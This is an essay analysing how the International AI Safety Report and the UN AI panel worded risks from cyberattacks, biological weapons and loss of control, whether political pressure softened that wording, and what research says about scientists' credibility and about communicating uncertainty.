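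The summary contains one clear overstatement, that an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". According to the section on cyberattacks, the 77% covers only vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and the agent also found some others. Nobody knows how many accidental flaws the software contained, so the share of them that the agent found is also unknown.

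The team also dropped a warning from its key findings on cyberattacks. In 2025 it wrote there that rapid progress made it "difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term". The 2026 key findings don't repeat this, although they describe more serious attacks.

### Attackers and defenders

Bengio's team has barely changed its statement on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In 2025 it wrote that AI's effect on the balance between them "remains unclear", and in 2026 that it "remains uncertain" which side will benefit more. The same AI can find a software flaw for a criminal to exploit or for the software's maker to fix.

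Two months after the 2026 edition appeared, it became much clearer how many software flaws AI could find. The UN panel's July report describes a project, begun in April, in which AI developers and large technology and financial companies used new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for weaknesses in widely used software. Within weeks, models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

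The makers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The UN panel called this a 1,000% surge, but by its own figures the increase was at least 1,310%. On a test of AI's ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

These results show that AI became much better at finding flaws, but not that attackers gained the advantage. Each of the 423 Firefox fixes closed a hole that an attacker might have used. Developers also restricted access to the strongest models so that selected defenders could use them first. That lead lasts only until attackers get comparable models. Bengio and colleagues had already warned that criminals can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where no company can monitor what they do.

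Users also have to install each fix. In 2025, Bengio's team described a dangerous transition in which attackers use AI to find flaws in old software faster than its users can repair them. Hospitals and small firms may be slow to adopt AI defences, and operators of power stations have to test changes carefully. Many systems stayed exposed for weeks after programmers fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw. The decades-old flaws that AI found in 2026 suggest the warning was a good one, but the team said little about the transition in the 2026 edition.

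A single verdict on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more can hide differences among defenders. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in software that a bank and a hospital both use, and the maker publishes fixes at once. The bank installs them within a day and is safer. The hospital takes three months, and in the meantime attackers can study the fixes to learn where the flaws are. "Uncertain" may be right about the overall effect, but we can be fairly confident that the hospital is worse off for those three months. In 2025 the team had at least said that attackers benefit when AI automates a task needed for attack but not the matching defence, or when they can use the best AI and some defenders can't.

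### Does the evidence explain the changes?

The wording on cyberattacks became stronger as AI went, in less than two years, from hacking badly protected websites to doing most of the work in a real intrusion. The statement about the balance between attackers and defenders was defensible in February, but after April it also needed to cover who would be slowest to install the fixes. The evidence from 2025 would already have supported that addition.

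The evidence also explains why the wording on biology became stronger between 2024 and 2025, when o1 began to write better plans than people with doctorates. The slightly milder 2026 conclusions look more like softening, since the models had improved again, but by then the team had studies of real people, which disagreed with one another. The 2025 conclusions had rested largely on written plans and test questions. The trial by Hong and colleagues came too late for the 2026 edition, which covered evidence only up to December 2025. Its result suggests that the team was right to be cautious about what the models of that time could do for novices, and that the 2025 wording may have been a little too strong.

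The evidence explains less well why the 2026 summary mentions only novices. In 2025 the key findings on biological and chemical weapons covered both experts and novices, and OpenAI's move from "low" to "medium" was about help for experts. The summary may have changed only because the companies' new safeguards were mainly about novices, but no study in the 2026 edition showed that the danger from experts had gone away.

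The trial's reassuring result is also becoming outdated. The models it tested are almost a year and a half old, and newer models are better at most of the skills a novice would want help with. Someone would need to repeat the trial with current models, preferably with trained biologists as well as novices, to find out whether the cautious wording of 2026 still fits.

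## Did political hostility reach the AI assessments?

Bengio's team planned and wrote its February 2026 edition in a year when American officials openly mocked worries about AI safety. Political pressure is therefore one possible reason the team stopped writing that some experts think loss of control is "likely". The hostility clearly changed what governments were willing to sign, but there is much less evidence that it changed what the scientists wrote.

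### What officials said and did

The first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety. France hosted the February 2025 summit, named it the AI Action Summit, and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a meeting with almost no room for discussing risk. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The International AI Safety Report, published less than two weeks earlier, was discussed in a back room.

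In a speech on 11 February, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He also said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", a line Axios (2025) was still quoting in September. But he added that he didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a break with the "pessimistic and foreboding" earlier summits, and recalled that *Wired* had called the Bletchley summit a "doom-obsessed mess".

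The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Britain complained that the text did not say enough about national security. Many observers guessed that the Americans disliked its language on diversity and inclusion. According to RUSI, *The Times* had reported that the US insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

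Refusing to sign was not in itself hostile to safety. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi called the leaked draft a betrayal of the two previous summits. The post also quoted the commentator Daniel Eth, who thought the US should refuse to sign if the text avoided discussing loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. So the change moved the institute away from everyday harms and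 towards catastrophic misuse. He also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs".

The US AI Safety Institute, which like its British counterpart dates from the Bletchley summit, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. David Sacks attacked "doomers" in August and Anthropic in October, while Bengio's team was writing its report.

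Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts of the second Safety Report but declined to sign the final version, which came out in February 2026. Nobody has said publicly whether they objected to the content. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have been leaving another international project.

The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN AI Panel, two of them American, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The US can't have been objecting to the panel's findings, because the panel had not written any.

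UN Secretary-General António Guterres was milder at the New Delhi summit that month, asking for "less hype, less fear". Guterres (2026) promised that the panel would supply "rigorous, independent scientific insight" to every country.

### The change since summer 2026

By July, Guterres sounded more urgent. When he presented the panel's first report, he told governments "do not wait".

The US government also began to treat the most capable models as a security problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days.

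These actions don't mean the administration had adopted Bengio's views. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The US sent only a working-level delegation to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and its speaker stressed AI adoption and economic growth. In written submissions before the meeting, governments' top priority was building their own capacity to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first.

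Still, a government that shuts down a model on security grounds can't easily dismiss worries about AI as alarmism. If fear of officials had held the scientists back in 2025, it should have had less effect by the time the UN panel wrote its September brief. That brief was blunter, but the Hugging Face break-in had happened in the meantime, so the timing can't show whether the break-in or reduced fear of officials mattered more.

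### What governments signed and what scientists wrote

Governments negotiate summit declarations word by word, but they don't negotiate the scientific reports. If hostility mainly affected politicians, the declarations should have softened while the reports stayed the same, and this is roughly what happened.

| Date | Text | Who settled the wording | Strongest language about the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
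| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| May 2024 | Interim Safety Report | Scientists | Hypothetical catastrophic harm from loss of control |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Governments | "Severe risks" |
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report | Scientists | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Governments | No mention of catastrophe |
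| February 2026 | Second full Safety Report | Scientists | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" |
| July 2026 | UN AI Panel's first report | Scientists | "Catastrophic outcomes" |

The Seoul statement used a weaker adjective than the Bletchley one but was more specific, naming AI systems that evade human oversight. The Paris statement had neither such an adjective nor any mention of such systems. Olson, a columnist, wrote that readers had to squint to find anything about safety in its 799 words. The G7 group of rich democracies also put more emphasis on safety in its AI statements for a time and then returned to prosperity, according to Lawfare.

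American pressure explains only part of this. The language had already begun to change in Seoul, while Joe Biden was president, and France had its own reasons for wanting a summit about investment. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, the French largely set the tone in Paris, but the Americans were the main reason talk of risk moved to the back rooms.

Ministers write some of the Safety Report's forewords, so the report contains a small sample of political language. In the 2024 edition, South Korea's science minister warned of autonomous systems "exceeding human control", and Britain's technology secretary wrote of guarding against "downside risks and harms". In 2026, Britain's AI minister wrote about trust, adoption, growth and prosperity, and never used the word "risk". India's minister mentioned dangerous capabilities but tied safety closely to inclusion. In the same edition,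 the scientists described how people might use AI to build weapons or lose control of it.

The dates are also evidence against a simple link between political hostility and milder assessments. Bengio's interim report, the mildest of the three on loss of control, appeared in May 2024, when the governments behind it were unusually receptive to warnings about extreme risks. His team finished writing the much stronger January 2025 edition two months before Vance spoke. Only the 2026 edition could reflect the attacks of 2025, and it kept the phrase about extinction.

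One change in the wording in 2026 does fit political pressure. Sacks mocked fears of runaway machines, and Kyle's institute made weapons and cyberattacks its priority. Someone who wanted to avoid ridicule in 2025 would therefore have been careful about loss of control but could have written freely about misuse, and the wording changed in roughly that way. But the evidence on misuse had also grown more concrete, which could have produced the same pattern without any pressure.

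### Money and staff

Britain commissioned the Safety Report, and British government staff make up most of the secretariat that runs it day to day. Bengio and colleagues name 14 secretariat members, nine from the government's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the secretariat may collate the advisory panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise the chair on "making the report suitable for a policy audience". An official in that role could suggest calmer wording without ordering anyone to use it.

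The chair, however, has the final say on wording. The British government says on its web page for Bengio's 2025 edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is weak evidence, because the government is vouching for its own restraint, but nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. The institute also had no obvious motive to play down catastrophic misuse, which is the danger it now exists to study.

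The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Unlike the US, which gave nothing, none of the three governments is known for attacking "doomers". The panel's secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy agenda. To protect the panel's independence, the three staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters.

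Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel did not publish how much each donor gave, on what conditions, or its members' individual declarations of interests. They stress that these gaps are "not evidence of capture". They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work, and they want a firewall between the scientists and the UN office.

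### Experts whom governments nominate

The Safety Report's advisory panel gives governments a more direct way to comment, and many of the nominees are officials. A July 2025 list of Bengio's advisers includes France's national AI coordinator, an adviser at the European AI Office and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department.

At least one nominee pressed for a milder report. Ciarán Seoighe, a senior official at Ireland's research funding agency, objected in 2024 that the interim edition's tone was "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. An appendix to the interim edition records his objection.

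This is the clearest evidence that someone nominated by a government asked for softer language, but it is poor evidence of political hostility. Seoighe said in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that he acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so he may have been passing on scientists' opinions. He also asked for more about human rights and the harm AI could do to democracy, which is not what Vance wanted. Bengio's next edition was more alarming than the previous one.

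The appendix is also limited as evidence because it records only the objections that remained at the end. If panel members asked the writers to tone down ten sentences and the writers agreed to nine, the appendix would contain one complaint, the same as if the members had objected to only one sentence. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no appendix of differing views. Everyone may have been satisfied, or the writers may have made the requested changes before anyone needed to complain formally.

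Outsiders also can't see what the Americans asked for in their comments on the 2026 drafts. If the writers weakened the report to keep US support, they didn't keep it, but the weaker wording would remain.

Governments fought in advance over how much influence they would have on the UN panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments give administrative guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any such link. The members now serve as UN "experts on mission", so each has promised not to take instructions from any government. But a member who depends on a government for a job or a research grant may still follow its wishes without being instructed to.

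### Comments from AI companies

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He later reasoned that companies did much of the relevant research, and asked them for evidence. Eighteen companies and about 30 civil-society groups reviewed the 2026 edition.

The team first wrote about extinction in its own voice in January 2025, after the companies had joined. If the companies were watering the report down, its language should have become weaker at that point. Their involvement also doesn't easily explain the weaker phrase of 2026, because they had reviewed the edition that said "likely".

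Company influence could have grown between the two editions, but it is unclear whether that would lead to overstating or understating the danger, since critics accuse some companies of exaggerating it.

Companies have more influence through the evidence they publish than through their comments. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warned about developers testing their own systems, then relied heavily on developers' test results to show how fast AI was advancing. Both assessments have this problem. Scientists can't include a worrying result that a company doesn't publish, even if they are willing to report it.

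### The narrower scope of 2026

The biggest change in the 2026 Safety Report was its narrower scope. The team covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. A team afraid of the doomer label would have done the reverse, because bias and copyright are safe, familiar topics, and dropping them left loss of control and biological weapons more exposed.

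Yet politics may have influenced the choice. Two of the dropped subjects match ones that governments had recently objected to. The British institute had given up its focus on bias, and the US had reportedly kept the environment out of the Paris statement. If officials influenced the scope, they made the report focus more on catastrophe.

Scientists might also narrow a report for tactical reasons. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in the RUSI commentary that a tight focus on the most advanced models would be more likely to win American support than broad rules for the whole of society, because it would threaten American policy less. Bengio's team was planning the new edition from February to July 2025, while people were making such arguments. Nobody has shown that the team followed this advice, and the US did not support the new edition.

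Bengio and colleagues give a simpler explanation. They say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and the UN panel could cover the broader subjects. This is plausible, because the panel does cover jobs, children's rights and the environment. The Bletchley Declaration, which led to the series, had also singled out the dangers of frontier AI.

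### Expecting to be attacked

The writers may also have censored themselves, as De Pryck suspects some IPCC authors do. Testimony is almost the only evidence for this.

On 1 July Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, called its report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a computer-generated transcript from the United Nations. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim" but build towards the centre. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and what remained was the minimum that everyone accepted.

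Ressa, the co-chair, believes the report is milder than its authors' concerns, but she attributes this to the need for agreement rather than to fear. In principle, that need would have made it just as hard for members who thought AI progress was about to stall to get their view into the report. Ressa was also trying to get journalists to take a cautious document seriously, which gave her a reason to say that the truth was worse.

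The panel also had little time to negotiate. According to Ressa, the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. A panel that is days from its deadline can easily cut a contested sentence that it might have kept after six months of argument.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also seems to have had the charge of alarmism in mind. Its first paragraph promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as judging the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is close to Guterres's plea for less hype and less fear. By that definition, a frightening conclusion is balanced if the data support it, so nobody has to soften it. Even so, a committee may find it easier to match each danger with a benefit. The summary calls the potential benefits "enormous" before it mentions the "considerable risks". But Bengio had also stressed balance in 2024, before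 the attacks from Washington, so the word alone is weak evidence that the attacks had an effect.

The clearest effect of politics on the UN report is that it makes no recommendations. At the July press conference, a reporter compared the panel with the IPCC and asked whether it should at least warn that one direction "could be the end of humanity". Bengio replied that others would handle policy, and that truth "gets distorted" when scientists mix it with people's preferences. He said people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. He had said earlier that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". Ressa added that leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

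Bengio and Ressa therefore shaped the report with hostile readers in mind, but they described holding back advice, not estimates of danger. The Safety Report had followed the same rule against giving advice since 2024. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it made no recommendations "as requested", and the British government had published that rule a year before Vance's speech.

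No writer of either assessment seems to have said publicly that they weakened a sentence for fear of being called a doomer. Many of them do not avoid controversy. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned about AI for years, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. But the less famous contributors, who did most of the writing, have more to lose.

### Critics on the other side

Much of the published criticism of the UN panel is that it says too much about catastrophe. Tucker and colleagues ask why the July report emphasized advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harm existing systems do in much less depth. They suggest that these priorities reflect the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report shifts the blame from people to machines.

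Several of these critics want more regulation, and they are not allies of Vance or Sacks. A writer on the panel who is worried about criticism may therefore hear from officials that talk of catastrophe will hold back innovation, and from academics that it distracts from discrimination and corporate power. Both criticisms give the writer a reason to say less about extinction.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although the General Assembly had asked it to document them. This criticism is useful to anyone who suspects understatement, because the phrase "broad consensus" hides how members' views differed. If the panel had reported that, say, six members thought a catastrophic loss of control likely and ten thought it implausible, readers could have judged the risk for themselves.

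### What would settle the matter

The most useful document would be the draft in which "likely to occur" disappeared from the Safety Report's account of loss of control. If the phrase was missing from the first draft, before any government or company had commented, outside reviewers didn't remove it. If it disappeared later, the comments from that round should show who objected and why. An official's comment that the sentence sounded alarmist would be evidence of political pressure, while a scientist's comment citing a new survey of experts would be evidence of ordinary revision.

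Unlike the IPCC, neither AI assessment appears to have published such records. The UK government's 2024 rules call for an "open and publicly known" process, subject to government confidentiality. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts, then final versions after consultation. The panel has published a "preliminary" report and an unedited brief, but both are finished texts, released without the comments made on them. Tucker and colleagues have asked the panel for meeting summaries, records of deliberation and replies to expert feedback.

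Reviewers may be less frank if they know their comments will be published. Releasing the comments a year later, or giving the reviewer's type of employer instead of a name, could reduce this problem. Researchers might be able to get the comments sooner through a freedom-of-information request, because the Safety Report's secretariat sits mostly inside a British government department. However, officials could refuse to release other governments' comments to protect international relations.

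Even a complete set of drafts would not show what the writers decided not to write. A secret ballot could reveal such omissions if it also asked the writers whether they had left anything out because of how critics might react. The 2026 Safety Report had just over 30 writers and the UN panel has 40 members, so the ballot could be done in an afternoon.

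## Does restraint protect credibility, and what does it cost?

Even if scientists have understated a danger, they may have been wise to do so. Defenders of restraint usually argue that people stop listening to scientists who sound alarmed, so a mild report that governments trust does more good than a blunt one they ignore. Hansen accepted a version of this argument when he wrote that the IPCC's caution helped win governments over, and Ciarán Seoighe made a similar case for a less gloomy AI report. Researchers have tested parts of this claim about how audiences behave.

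### Do people stop trusting alarmed scientists?

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans each read about a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and then saw one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the posts represented six levels of advocacy, from a bare finding (carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million) to calls for particular policies.

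Wilson seemed as credible when he wanted to limit emissions from coal power plants as when he only reported evidence. His credibility fell slightly, and only when he called for more nuclear power plants. One of the researchers added, in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Scientists may therefore gain little by toning down their statements to win over hostile readers, who distrust them anyway.

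A scientist can recommend a policy calmly, though, so advocacy is not quite the same as alarm. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) came closer to testing alarm itself. It showed 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional Professor Wilson, who was neutral, optimistic or "extremely scared" about the future. On a seven-point scale, the frightened Wilson scored 5.01 for credibility and the neutral one 4.86, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.05 to +0.35, so expressing fear probably reduced Wilson's credibility very little, if at all.

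Readers found his frightened post more emotionally intense, but they rated the risk of climate change about the same (4.86 against 4.76) and were no more willing to act.

Activism somewhat reduces scientists' credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked 491 Americans to compare a scientist who went to rallies with one who gave public lectures. The activist scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the lecturer 5.65. In a second study, with 636 people, the activist had helped to block trains and been arrested. Participants rated this scientist's findings 6.71 out of 10 for credibility, against 8.15 for a colleague who only taught and did research. They also trusted the activist's whole field slightly less.

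Part of that gap may come from how the two were described, since the activist urged people to take "drastic action" while the colleague provided "evidence-based information". In any case, writing "very likely" instead of "likely" in an IPCC report is different from civil disobedience such as blocking a train.

None of these experiments tested the ministers and officials who read the assessments, or the colleagues who decide who gets invited to write the next one. Their reactions may matter most to an assessment's authors. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with other scientists. Van Eck and van der Meer note that scientists may fear their colleagues more. If so, restraint may protect a scientist's career even if the public would have tolerated plain speaking.

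### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A scientist who reports a tail risk must admit that the central estimate could be badly wrong. Many scientists worry that admitting this makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one, participants read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only that number, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

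The researchers measured effects in *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by only 0.03. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

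The vague sentence also contained less information, so people had good reason to trust the number less. A reader told only that a figure could be "somewhat higher" doesn't know whether to add a thousand or a million. These figures described the past and present, and their ranges were fairly narrow. A forecast of sea level in 2100 is much less certain, and the actual level may exceed the forecast by much more than it would fall short.

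*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when they gave the best and worst cases along with their prediction, but giving only the worst case did not increase trust. According to Stanford News (2019), the gain may disappear if scientists add that nobody can quantify the full consequences. This is a problem for anyone assessing the risk of losing control of AI, because an honest assessment often has to include that caveat.

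### How readers hear "very likely"

When scientists soften their words, readers can soften them further. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has studied how the public reads the IPCC's likelihood terms. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but members of the public put it at 62% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found that people across 24 countries and 17 languages also interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends.

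In the invented harbour town, the quay had a 92% chance of flooding. If the committee writes "very likely", an average reader takes that to mean about 62%. If the committee writes "likely" to be cautious, the reader probably assumes an even lower chance, because the wording already understates the risk and the reader then underestimates what the wording means.

At the low end of the probability scale, readers overestimate danger because they take "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the IPCC intended. But people can also underestimate danger by treating "unlikely" as if it meant "never". When psychologists show people a chart of past floods and ask them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km", people tend to choose a distance greater than any on the chart.

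Readers understand the IPCC's probability terms better when percentages appear beside them, but the improvement is smaller than one would hope. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, report that 27% of participants in the international study understood the terms correctly, compared with 40% when the percentages followed in brackets. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print the numbers and to let authors narrow the ranges where the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

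### When the forecast turns out wrong

A scientist's credibility also depends on what happens after a forecast. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about a volcano whose lava might travel 3.5 kilometres. A volcanologist described this as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both. Participants then learned that the lava had travelled that far. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after giving only the number. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" damaged credibility significantly more than the number alone, which suggests that anyone who follows Budescu's advice should put the number first. A second experiment, about floods and forest fires, also found that the word damaged credibility more than numbers did.

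This is evidence against restraint, since the volcanologist lost trust by seeming to play down the risk of an event that then happened. But Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that the advantage of numbers reversed when the unlikely event didn't happen, which is the usual outcome. The advantage disappeared for high-probability forecasts. So a scientist whose frightening forecast turns out wrong can't expect much protection from having given a percentage.

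Both studies compare ways of wording a forecast. To test the defence of restraint, a study would have to compare how much trust scientists lose after a false alarm with how much they lose after missing a real danger. It would also have to follow the same people over several forecasts, because one false alarm may do little harm but a series of them may make people stop listening.

Some older evidence suggests that caution can worry people. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* describes small experiments in which people who read that authorities had taken precautions against electromagnetic fields felt more threatened than people who read of none. In the second experiment, with roughly 80 people, precautions also lowered trust in how well the public's health was protected. AI companies that add safeguards because they can't rule out a danger may meet the same reaction. The added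 worry is not necessarily a mistake, though, because a company's decision to take precautions is some evidence that the danger is real.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another reason some critics want AI experts to say less about extinction is that they think such talk draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

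In two of the studies, the catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests. In the third and largest study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People in every group in that study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

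That is good evidence about what people worry about just after reading some headlines, but weaker evidence about politics, where attention is scarce. Survey respondents can give both dangers a high rating, but parliaments have limited time to debate them and research funders have limited money to divide between them.

Campaigners also disagree about whether talk of extinction works. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that it has failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, campaigners have reason to choose a different subject, but a risk assessment should still report a danger whether or not doing so moves anyone to act.

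### How likely must a danger be before one acts?

The harm from understating a risk depends on how a report changes decisions. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p*, and someone must either act against it or wait. They can err by acting when the danger is not real or by waiting when it is.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act | No mistake | False alarm, costing *F* |
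| Wait | Missed danger, costing *M* | No mistake |

Acting leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the harbour town could strengthen its sea wall for 20 million dollars, which would prevent 1 billion dollars of damage if the sea rose high enough to break the old wall. A false alarm would cost 20 million. A missed danger would cost 980 million, which is the damage minus the money the town saved by not building. The probability above which the town should build is therefore 20 ÷ (20 + 980), or 2%. The committee's fair estimate was 5%, so the town should build.

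If the committee reports 1% instead, the town leaves the wall alone. It saves 20 million dollars but accepts an expected loss of 50 million, so on average it is 30 million worse off. If the true figure were 60% and the committee reported 40%, the town would still build the wall, and the larger understatement would do no harm. Understatement does harm when it moves the reported probability below the threshold for acting, and that threshold is low for very harmful events. "Very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale covers everything from 0 to 10%, so the town can't decide whether to build from those words alone.

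Defenders of restraint can use the same rule. Suppose that building a wall that proved unnecessary would also make people ignore later warnings, costing another 40 million dollars. The false alarm now costs 60 million, and the threshold rises to 60 ÷ 1,040, or about 5.8%. The 5% risk is below that, so the town should wait. Lost credibility can therefore be a good reason not to act. It is a weaker reason to misreport the 5%, because the town can include the cost of lost trust in its calculation.

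*Big bang, low bar* applies similar reasoning to AI. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The essay criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The rule is easy to abuse when the possible loss is human extinction, because *M* becomes so large that the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any precaution against nearly any frightening story seems justified. But precautions can fail, and if the stronger wall had only a 50% chance of holding, the town's threshold would double to 4%. A precaution can also create new dangers, as some people fear a badly designed halt to AI development would. Applying the rule then means comparing one catastrophe with another, and the result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well.

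### Should scientists weigh the costs?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid such judgments even when they only decide what to believe. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has decided the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

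In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. She gave the example of studies testing whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as cancer makes governments more likely to regulate a harmless exposure, while not counting them makes governments more likely to permit a harmful one. Any probability that someone later calculates from the slides depends on that choice.

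If Rudner and Douglas are right, asking for extra evidence of danger implies a judgment about which error is worse. A committee that announces a danger only once it is 95% sure is behaving as if *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*) were 0.95, which makes a false alarm 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That weighting may be sensible for an astronomical finding with few practical consequences, but it is hard to defend when the danger is a collapsing ice sheet.

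Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. This is useful because readers have different thresholds for acting. The harbour town should act on a 5% risk, but a café owner on the quay with a threshold of 20% should not. A committee that writes "the wall will probably hold" instead of giving the probability makes the decision for both of them, and that decision is wrong for the town.

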